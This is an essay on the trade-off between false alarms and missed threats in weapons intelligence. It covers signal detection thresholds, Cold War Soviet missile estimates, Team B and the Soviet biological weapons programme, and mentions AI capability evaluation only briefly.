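# False Alarms and Missed Threats in Weapons Assessment, and What Their Costs Imply for AI

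## The two errors and how their costs set a threshold

Weapons assessment means judging, from incomplete evidence, whether a state or an armed group has a weapon, a weapons programme or the means to build one. Intelligence agencies do most of this work, and international inspectors do some. States often hide what they have, and a few pretend to have more, so assessors rely on satellite photographs, intercepted messages, informants and records of what a country has bought. Governments use these judgements when deciding whether to negotiate, impose sanctions, buy arms or go to war. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now have to make a similar judgement before releasing a model, about whether it has a dangerous ability such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

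An assessor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a judgement that a weapon, programme or dangerous capability exists when it does not, or is much larger than it is. A missed threat is a judgement that one does not exist when it does, or is small when it is large. The best-known false alarm is the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Making fewer errors of one kind usually means making more of the other, so an institution has to decide, openly or by default, how much worse one kind is.

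### Why overlapping evidence makes some errors unavoidable

The mathematics of this trade-off comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of the military's need to spot aircraft on radar. A radar operator sees echoes of varying strength, some from aircraft and some from noise, and must decide how strong an echo has to be to raise the alarm. The psychologist Gary McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, applied the theory to intelligence analysis. Much like the operator, an analyst has evidence of varying strength and must decide whether to alert someone or stay quiet.

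Suppose an agency scores every country on how suspicious its conduct looks, counting unusual purchases, guarded sites and scientists who stop publishing. Countries with a secret weapons programme will score higher on average. But some innocent countries buy the same equipment for a fertiliser plant, and some guilty ones hide their work well, so the two groups' scores overlap. When a country's score falls in the overlap, the evidence is ambiguous or misleading, and putting pressure on the analysts won't change that. They can only choose whether to risk more false alarms or more missed programmes, by moving the score above which they report a programme.

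The hit rate is the share of real programmes that the agency reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent countries that it reports. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so neither rate alone shows how good the agency is. An agency that accused every country would catch every programme, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

The measure of skill is discrimination, which is how well the evidence separates real threats from absent ones, whatever cut-off the agency uses. The usual statistic for it is d′ ("d prime"), which equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the two curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the agency is guessing. Better sources or analysis push the curves apart, which is the only way to reduce both errors at once.

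### The threshold formula

Where should the cut-off lie? Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. An institution that acts loses something only if the threat is absent, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it does nothing, it loses only if the threat is real, and its expected loss is p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper choice once p × C_M exceeds (1 − p) × C_FA. The two sides are equal at

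p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

and p* is the decision threshold, the probability above which the institution should act as if the threat were real. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If R is the error-cost ratio, C_M divided by C_FA, then p* = 1 / (1 + R). Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm gives 10%, and a miss 99 times as costly gives 1%.

This is a standard result in decision theory, but its assumptions often fit weapons cases poorly. One assumption is that the institution has exactly two actions, whereas a government can usually inspect, threaten, impose sanctions or wait for more evidence. Each of these has its own costs and so its own threshold. For example, requesting an inspection makes sense at a probability far too low to justify an air strike.

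The formula also assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a strike would destroy only half of an arsenal, and so prevent half the damage, the formula should use half the cost of a miss, which raises a 10% threshold to 18%.

Last, it treats each alarm as separate from the ones before it. In practice, a false alarm may make people less likely to believe later warnings, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Someone who expects this effect should add the future loss to C_FA and set a higher threshold.

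### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 have a secret programme. The evidence separates these 10 from the other 90 by 1.5 standard deviations (d′ = 1.5). Each false alarm costs one unit and each miss costs nine.

| Cut-off | Programmes caught | False-alarm rate | Programmes missed | Innocent countries accused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 50% | 0.7 | 45 | 51 |
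| Middle | 77% | 23% | 2.3 | 20 | 41 |
| Strict | 50% | 7% | 5 | 6 | 51 |

The middle cut-off has the lowest cost of any possible cut-off. It lies halfway between the two peaks, at the score that a guilty country and an innocent one are equally likely to produce. Such a score leaves the probability of a programme at its initial 10%, which is also the threshold the formula gives for a cost ratio of nine. The lenient cut-off amounts to acting at a probability of about 3.5%, and the strict one at about 25%.

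Under the best policy, then, the agency makes about 28 accusations, and about 20 of them are wrong. So many are wrong because the base rate, the share of cases in which there is anything to find, is low. A critic who looked only at the accusations would call the agency reckless. McClelland's chapter in *Intelligence Analysis*, edited by Fischhoff and Chauvin (2011), has a similar example from drug testing. A company believes that 2% of its employees use drugs, and its test catches 95% of users while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees, the test flags 19 users and 49 non-users. This test is a much better detector than the one in the country example, but only 28% of the people it flags use drugs.

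Percentage correct is a bad score for the same reason. An agency that never reported a programme would classify 90 of the 100 countries correctly, while one using the middle cut-off would classify only 77 correctly. But never reporting a programme costs 90 units, because it misses all ten, while the middle cut-off costs 41.

The best cut-off also depends heavily on the weights. If misses and false alarms had equal weight, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the best cut-off would catch only about a quarter of the programmes while accusing about one innocent country. Better evidence helps whatever the weights are. With the cost ratio back at nine, widening the gap between the groups from 1.5 to 2 standard deviations lowers the smallest achievable cost from 41 to about 29 and reduces both misses and false alarms.

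### Probability and confidence level

The p in the formula is a probability. American agencies also give many of their judgements a confidence level of high, moderate or low. This level rates the evidence behind the judgement, but readers easily confuse it with a probability.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines a set of probability terms. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95 to 99%. It allows analysts to base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the subject. It bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

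That rule has not cleared up the confusion. A 2019 paper by National Intelligence University researchers, which the government later released (National Intelligence University, 2024), gives two invented examples. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, is a plausible judgement. That Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, with low confidence, is nonsense, because nobody can be nearly sure of something on evidence they barely trust. So the two ratings are distinct but not independent. The researchers found that agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and that years of revised guidance had failed to produce a clear definition. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser (2014) also note that both analysts and decision makers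 often struggle to say what "confidence" means.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that confidence is most helpful when it indicates how far a probability might shift in response to new information. Suppose two countries each have a 12% chance of hiding a programme, and a government's threshold for acting is 10%. If the agencies have studied the first country for decades, the figure will probably stay at 12% and there is little reason to wait. If the estimate for the second rests on one defector, a month of further work might bring it down to 2% or up to 40%, and waiting could be very useful if delay does little harm. The simple formula leaves this out because it doesn't include the option of gathering more information before deciding. Low confidence is no reason to lower p, though, so it is a mistake to read "low confidence" as "probably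 false".

The probability terms are also rather coarse for this purpose. A threshold of 10% falls inside the band for "very unlikely", so a minister who reads that a programme is very unlikely cannot tell whether the analysts mean 6%, in which case he should do nothing, or 18%, in which case he should act. When missing a threat is very costly, the decision depends on differences between low probabilities, which the standard terms do little to distinguish.

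### Inferring an institution's weights from its conduct

Institutions rarely state their error-cost ratio, but an observer can sometimes infer it from their decisions. An institution that acts at probability p must have a threshold no higher than p, and so an error-cost ratio of at least (1 − p) / p. Acting at 50% implies a ratio of at least 1, acting at 20% a ratio of at least 4, and acting at 5% a ratio of at least 19. Declining to act at p implies a ratio of at most (1 − p) / p. A single decision gives only a bound, since a government that acted at 50% might also have acted at 5%. If the same government takes an action at 20% and declines to take it at 10%, with the same stakes, its ratio lies between 4 and 9, but such pairs of decisions are rare in the historical record.

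The search for Osama bin Laden shows why it matters to know p. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the officials' estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. President Obama ordered the raid, and Friedman said in a 2014 radio interview on WUSF that Obama had treated the odds as a coin flip. Friedman thought this was a poor reading of the estimates because it gave most weight to the lowest and least credible ones. If Obama did put the chance at 50%, his decision implies that he considered missing bin Laden at least as bad as raiding the wrong house.

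Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes that Obama ever settled on 50/50. He points to Obama's later complaint that the discussion had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and argues that Obama decided without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If Kay is right, there is no single p to put into the formula. The lowest estimate, 30%, would imply that a miss was at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while the highest would imply only that it was at least a nineteenth as bad. The inference is of little use here because nobody knows which number governed the decision.

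Assessments usually contain no numbers at all. McClelland searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint written judgements of the American intelligence agencies, and found that they rarely used the defined probability words and often used vaguer ones such as "could". In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited used the official scale. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with McClelland's findings.

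Other motives are a harder problem, because the inference assumes that the institution acted because of the threat. A government that wanted to remove a hostile regime anyway may see little harm, or even a benefit, in a war fought over absent weapons, so its conduct reveals little about how it weighs a miss. McClelland suggests that American terrorism analysts have learned that avoiding blame for a miss matters much more than how many false alarms they raise. Their warnings may therefore reflect the harm that blame would do to them, which can be very different from the harm that the error would do to the country.

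### The beta-shift cycle

If blame affects the threshold, changes in blame will move it. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this movement the beta-shift cycle, after "beta", the signal detection term for the threshold. When critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises its threshold and becomes more likely to miss the next threat, without having become any better at telling real threats from absent ones.

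They illustrate the point with two equally skilled imaginary forecasters who have to tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Forecaster A has been criticised for false alarms and tolerates many misses to avoid a single false alarm. Forecaster B has been criticised for misses and tolerates many false alarms to avoid a single miss. On a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate, both lie on the same curve of constant accuracy, A towards the bottom and B towards the top. Blame can move them along this curve, but only better discrimination can move them to a higher one, where each could keep his own priorities and still have more hits and fewer false alarms.

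McClelland thinks that a missed threat in the Persian Gulf probably made commanders there more willing to risk a false alarm. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet and judged it not to be hostile. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland suggests a similar link between the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons that soon followed.

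Each of these sequences has only two events, and chance alone will sometimes produce a miss followed by a false alarm. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. Many have found that people shift their thresholds when the costs of the errors change, which makes a shift in real agencies likely but doesn't show how large it is. Different parts of an agency may also shift differently. McClelland suspects that after Iraq, analysts who warn about weapons of mass destruction became more reluctant to sound an alarm, while those who work on terrorism remained eager to sound one.

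Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the gains from better accountability with curves that, apart from the diagonal line representing guessing, they call "purely speculative". Nobody knows which curve describes the American agencies or how much the agencies could improve before reaching the limits of what is predictable. The claim that they could do much better is therefore still a hypothesis, though the distinction between threshold and discrimination does not depend on the curves.

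Their remedy begins with separating judgements of probability from judgements of value. Analysts would state numerical probabilities and be scored for accuracy, with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Elected officials would decide how much worse one error is than the other. People disagree about whether assessors should weigh the consequences of errors at all. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the case for letting them do so as the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. Under this defence, an analyst may reasonably inflate the probability if nothing else will bring about the right policy, because underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one.

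The problem with that defence is that the costs can be counted twice. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of a weapons programme is 4% but writes 15%, because a miss would be terrible. A minister who has already allowed for this by setting his threshold at 10% reads 15% and acts. The government has then acted on a true estimate of 4%, which is justified only if a miss is at least 24 times as costly as a false alarm, although the minister's own ratio was nine. Nobody chose the higher ratio, and it could not be found in the documents afterwards.

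Scoring probabilities would also face practical objections. A warning may lead a government to prevent the event it predicted, and the record will then list a sound forecast as a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge this but still prefer rough measures with known flaws to none. Scores could nevertheless help. McClelland cites an experiment in which Dutch weather forecasters became markedly more accurate in the year after they learned that they had been overforecasting. However, weather forecasters find out within about a day whether they were right, whereas a weapons analyst may wait decades.

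On the question of values, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies keep a neutral score and also offer officials a choice of weighted scores, which treat misses as worse than false alarms to different degrees. The journalist Ron Suskind portrayed Vice President Cheney as finding even a 1% chance of a miss on Iraq intolerable. Under the proposed system, an official with that view could publicly defend the corresponding error-cost ratio of about 99, but could not press the analysts for a higher estimate.

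Tetlock and Mellers doubt that politicians would welcome the task. Few would want to admit to any tolerance for missing a radiological attack on an American city. But zero tolerance, taken literally, sets p* at zero, which means the agencies would have to accept unlimited false alarms. A politician who foresaw this might well prefer to leave the weights unstated and blame the analysts later.

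## Soviet missiles: too many, then too few

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many nuclear missiles and bombers the Soviet Union had and how many more it would build. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a history of CIA analysis, Raymond Garthoff writes that estimators often made worst-case estimates, leaning towards the most dangerous plausible reading of the evidence. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could bring "disaster and defeat", while an overestimate would only mean that the country had bought more protection than it needed.

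The insurance argument depends on a very high error-cost ratio. If missing a Soviet build-up would be 19 times as bad as preparing for one that never came, the government should prepare even when the probability of a build-up is only 5%. Garthoff thinks policymakers should have decided whether to prepare for the likeliest threat or the most dangerous one, but nobody ever asked them directly. Analysts sometimes made that choice for them by raising the estimate.

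### The missile gap

The first large overestimate was of bombers. Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 tankers. U-2 spy planes gathered information on Soviet aircraft factories, and by 1958 the CIA had dispelled the idea of a "bomber gap". By then the agencies were more worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

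US intelligence agencies' early forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were fairly good. From 1954 until March 1957 they expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to what happened. But in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) moved the forecast up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, when the agencies now expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten missiles. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

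The agencies had seen only four launches from the new test range, and two of those had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought flight tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun. The figures of 100 and 500 were estimates of what Soviet factories and construction crews could probably achieve. The agencies treated these estimates as a forecast because they also believed the Soviet Union would build a large force as fast as it could.

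By August 1960 the agencies still could not identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. In the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the size of the programme. They drew up three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it found most likely. For mid-1963 the Director of Central Intelligence chose 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. For mid-1961, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Director projected 150 missiles, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. In December 1960 the Air Force projected up to 1,200 by mid-1965.

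Part of the disagreement was about why the Soviet Union had stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected unsolved technical problems. The Army was also right to complain that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

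In June 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. On 6 September the acting CIA director, General Cabell, sent President Kennedy an assessment that this was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*). On 21 September the agencies formally cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said they expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, State Department edition). They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, which Garthoff attributes largely to satellite photographs. The Air Force dissented and kept its estimate at about 50 launchers.

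The actual number was four, and even the Army and Navy, the most cautious of the agencies, had projected more than ten times as many. Soviet leaders had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and decided to wait for a better one. They had also encouraged the error. Cabell told Kennedy that the Soviets had worked hard to create an image of great missile strength through propaganda.

During the same years, the agencies underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they thought it would want about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not most of the United States. The force eventually reached 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary sees the world as you do. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance, but the Soviet Union had American and NATO nuclear forces close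 to its borders. If the agencies had simply set a low threshold for Soviet threats, we would expect them to have overestimated these missiles too.

### The underestimates of the 1960s

After the correction, the long-range forecasts were too low for years. The figures in the table come from Garthoff and from State Department records.

| Forecast made in | For | ICBM launchers forecast | Later count |
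|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 to 700 | 105–120 (October 1963) |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 (Air Force: 250) | 105–120 (October 1963) |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 (Air Force: 600–900) | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force's 1964 estimate was far too low. The final count might have been higher if a 1972 arms agreement had not frozen the number of launchers.

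In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter used this record to attack the belief, held by many critics of American defence policy, that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces, armed against the exaggerated threat and so drove an arms race. He compared 51 newly declassified forecasts from the Secretary of Defense's annual Posture Statements to Congress for 1962 to 1972 with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates the forecasts covered.

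Each of the 51 forecasts gave a range. The low end never exceeded the later count, and the midpoint exceeded it only twice. Even the high end fell short in 42 cases. If the forecasters had been as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, about half of the midpoints should have been too high.

The average midpoint was 67% of the later number for ICBMs, 74% for submarine-launched missiles, 77% for medium bombers and 91% for heavy bombers. Wohlstetter thought these figures made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles in each total already existed or were under construction at the time of the forecast. When he counted only the missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet started building, he found that it added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the midpoints implied.

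How widely the result holds depends on his choice of data. He preferred the Posture Statements to the intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and the Secretary used them to justify weapons programmes. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range exceeded the highest national intelligence estimate. If so, the intelligence estimates would have looked no better, and Garthoff's review of those estimates found the same bias for ICBMs.

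The starting date is more open to objection, because a series that begins in 1962 leaves out the missile gap and covers only the years after the agencies had corrected it. Wohlstetter did not deny that the gap was an overestimate, and a decade of underestimates is enough to refute the claim that Soviet forces were "invariably" overestimated. But a single decade cannot show which error was more common over the whole Cold War. The 51 forecasts were also far from independent. All 11 ICBM forecasts, for example, concerned the same build-up, so one wrong belief about Soviet aims could have made them all wrong.

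He also counted only missiles and bombers. While the agencies were underestimating the number of missiles, they were overestimating other parts of the Soviet arsenal. In the late 1960s they forecast up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for missile defence, before a treaty and its later protocol limited each side to 100. The first Soviet missiles with several independently targeted warheads appeared in 1975, years later than the agencies had expected.

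The forecasters were wrong about missiles mainly because of what they believed about Soviet aims. A few hundred well-protected ICBMs would be enough to deter an American attack, so they assumed Soviet leaders would stop at about that number. In 1964 the agencies agreed without dissent that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this judgment hard to understand, because the United States also wanted above all to deter an attack, yet was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

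### Team B

As the Soviet force grew, some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, complained that the official estimates were complacent. They proposed that a group more sceptical of Soviet aims write a rival estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

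The historian Richard Pipes led the group that examined Soviet objectives, which became known as Team B, while two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defences. Several of the advisers behind the idea were also organising the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and arms control. Bush's experiment therefore compared the official estimators with people chosen because they disagreed with them, and it included no team inclined to think the official estimates overstated the Soviet threat.

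Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also criticised the agencies for suggesting that a weak economy might limit Soviet forces.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also overestimated the bomber's range and the accuracy of the two newest large Soviet ICBMs. It forecast a mobile missile-defence system and worried that the Soviet Union would turn its SS-20 intermediate-range missiles into ICBMs, but neither happened. Analysts later learned that Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending when Team B was describing an accelerating build-up.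 Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Team B found this lack of information ominous. If analysts using a worst-case method raise the alarm both when they find evidence of a weapon and when they find none, the evidence can't help them tell a real threat from a false alarm.

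Garthoff clearly dislikes Team B's politics, and readers should allow for that when he describes its motives, but the numbers of bombers and missiles don't depend on his opinion. He concedes that even now nobody can fully settle the debate over Soviet intentions, although he knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war. The critics also had good reason to complain at first, because the agencies had underestimated the Soviet ICBM force for years.

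The official estimates of the following decade were often too high as well. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the agencies' range for Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. In 1978 they calculated that Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to threaten the Minuteman force, the main American ICBMs, by 1980 or 1981. This "window of vulnerability" became a major political issue, until the agencies revised the accuracy figures and moved the date to the early 1990s. Garthoff says Team B had little direct influence on these estimates, although its report encouraged the military agencies in their dissents and made the CIA more cautious in its statements about Soviet aims.

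### What the errors cost

In 1960 it was reasonable to think that a missed threat could be disastrous. The agencies calculated that by late 1961 the Soviet Union would be able to severely damage most American bomber bases with its first salvo if its build-up followed the course the CIA director thought most likely. An American government that ignored a real lead of that size might have had to give way in a crisis, or might have tempted Soviet leaders to attack. Nobody can reliably quantify that risk, but the estimators wanted to guard against it.

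It is also hard to tell how much the missile gap cost the United States. The military writer John Gresham reports that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to size the new American ICBM force to match the Soviet one and had to depend on estimates. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers. Some of these were probably a response to the missile gap, since large weapons programmes are difficult to stop once begun. But the agencies had corrected their estimate more than a year before 1963, so the error cannot account for all of them. Wohlstetter adds that American spending on strategic forces was highest from 1956 to 1961 and then fell steadily. The high spending therefore began before Sputnik, and the missile gap did not set off a lasting rise.

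Garthoff's main objection to the insurance argument is that it ignores how the adversary will respond. Unlike house insurance, which doesn't make a fire more likely, an arms build-up against imaginary missiles can give the other side a reason to build real ones. American estimators nearly always treated Soviet plans as fixed, although those plans depended partly on what the United States did. From 1968 to 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 missiles and bombers, almost exactly the number the United States had added in the previous five years. This is consistent with a Soviet response to the American build-up, but Soviet leaders also wanted political equality with the United States and might have built many of these weapons anyway.

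If Garthoff is right, the estimators set their threshold too low because they left out part of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose again that a miss costs 19 times as much as the unnecessary weapons. If the Soviet response makes the full cost of a false alarm four times the price of those weapons, a miss costs only 4.75 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 17%.

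Wohlstetter denied that overestimates reliably lead to more weapons on either side. An exaggerated threat can convince a government that a response would be futile, which was McNamara's chief argument against a large missile-defence system. An underestimate can also encourage spending by making an ambitious programme look more useful than it is. These examples show that no fixed multiplier applies to a false alarm, but they do not support the insurance argument's assumption that the multiplier is always one.

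The underestimates of the 1960s did the United States little harm. The Soviet Union overtook it in ICBM launchers in 1969 and in total missiles and bombers in 1973. By then the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile, and in 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. It also had submarines and bombers that could retaliate even if an attack destroyed many of its ICBMs. The earlier false alarm may have helped, because a country with more missiles than it needed could underestimate its opponent for a while without much danger. This is the best point in favour of the insurance argument, though it depends on how much of the American force was built because of the supposed missile gap.

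Overestimating an adversary's weapons can also frighten the adversary, a harm that doesn't appear in any budget. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. American overestimates were at most one cause of the confrontation in those years, but Soviet officials who feared an attack are very unlikely to have seen the American build-up as only insurance.

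### Whether blame explains the swings

The estimates were too high, then too low, and then often too high again, which looks like the beta-shift cycle. Wohlstetter gave a similar account, in which public exposure of an error like the missile gap encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. He thought the missile gap was itself a reaction to an earlier miss. The agencies had discovered in 1957 that they had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test an ICBM, and Sputnik then drew public attention to the mistake.

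The 1961 correction does not fit the cycle well, because the agencies moved their threshold but also became much better at counting launchers, thanks to satellites. Garthoff found that their 1963 and 1966 estimates were accurate for the current force and the near future. Satellites could photograph half-built silos, but the forecasts for five or ten years ahead failed because they depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made.

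Some of those decisions came after the forecasts. In 1963 the agencies concluded that Soviet planners had reconsidered their ICBM programme during 1962 and made important changes. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) reported that the Soviet Union was testing two new types of ICBM and building protected silos for single missiles. A forecaster who described Soviet plans correctly in early 1962 could therefore still have predicted far too few missiles for 1967.

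A change in the Soviet programme does less to excuse the later forecasts. By 1968 the build-up was obvious, yet the agencies still forecast 1,100 to 1,500 ICBMs for 1978, fewer than the 1,601 that the Soviet Union had by 1975. Wohlstetter found that the agencies did not learn systematically as the evidence accumulated. Their belief that Soviet leaders wanted only a modest deterrent explains the repeated underestimates better than a general reluctance to raise alarms, since the same agencies were forecasting thousands of missile-defence launchers. Embarrassment over the missile gap may still have made that belief more attractive.

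Blame more plausibly explains the return to high estimates in the 1970s. The agencies had missed a large build-up, and influential critics were attacking them for it. Garthoff suspects that the agencies overestimated missile accuracy from 1977 to 1980 partly because they were overcompensating for earlier underestimates. But they also had new evidence from Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which had gone better than expected. Team B cannot have started that return, because every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, and the first of these appeared two years before Team B met.

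## Soviet biological weapons and the yellow rain charge

In the early 1980s, American agencies overestimated Soviet warheads and underestimated Soviet biological weapons, which use germs or natural poisons to harm people, animals or crops. During the same years, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union, probably falsely, of supplying such poisons for use in South-East Asia.

### The Soviet programme

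The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a biological weapons programme that dated from the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion to a decision Soviet leaders made between 1969 and 1971. They wanted to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses that were more effective weapons than natural ones.

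The Ministry of Defence had institutes at Kirov, which led the research, at Zagorsk, which specialised in viruses, and at Sverdlovsk, which mass-produced germs. It tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. Smallpox escaped from one of these tests in 1971 and killed several people. Other work went on in Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). Several other ministries and the Academy of Sciences also took part. In all, the programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg.

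By the early 1970s Soviet scientists had made weapons from the germs that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox, typhus and several other diseases, and from the toxin that causes botulism. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they later created anthrax that resisted several antibiotics, and germs meant to escape detection. In *Biohazard*, his account of his years in the programme, Alibek writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Outsiders cannot check these amounts, because the Soviet military's records remain secret.

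The Soviet programme was driven partly by a false alarm. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. But all the weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that American research continued and that their country had to keep up. The Bangor Daily News reports that American intelligence may have added to the alarm by spreading false stories of a secret American effort.

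Some Soviet officials also gained from the alarm. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind the West's. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over but may not have told the decision-makers.

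### What Western agencies believed

Western agencies missed part of the programme, but they had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. The CIA blamed weapons work for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that Soviet officials explained away. In January 1984 the American agencies judged, in CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), that the Soviet Union had begun using genetic engineering to develop weapons within the past decade. This was correct, and the date was roughly right.

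American and British intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but badly underestimated its size, which makes this a missed threat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's supposedly civilian institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than either country's intelligence had estimated. Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and supplied many more details. The Federation doesn't say whether the factor of ten refers to staff, sites or money, so it is best read as a rough measure of how surprised the agencies were.

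Better photographs helped correct the missile gap because an ICBM needs a launch site that a satellite can see. They would have helped less with this mistake. According to the 1984 estimate, a biological weapons programme might need no distinctive factories or stores, and large-scale production could probably begin within days or weeks. Research on weapons also looks much like research on medicines. The agencies doubted that even inspectors on the ground could reliably detect a violation in time. The evidence did so little to distinguish a weapons laboratory from an ordinary one that a lower threshold for raising the alarm would have caused many more false alarms about legitimate research.

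### What the miss cost

The Soviet Union did not use these weapons during the Cold War, so nobody in the West died because of the underestimate. But it did expose Western countries to risk. If an attack had come, they might have had fewer vaccines and drugs than they would have made with a better estimate.

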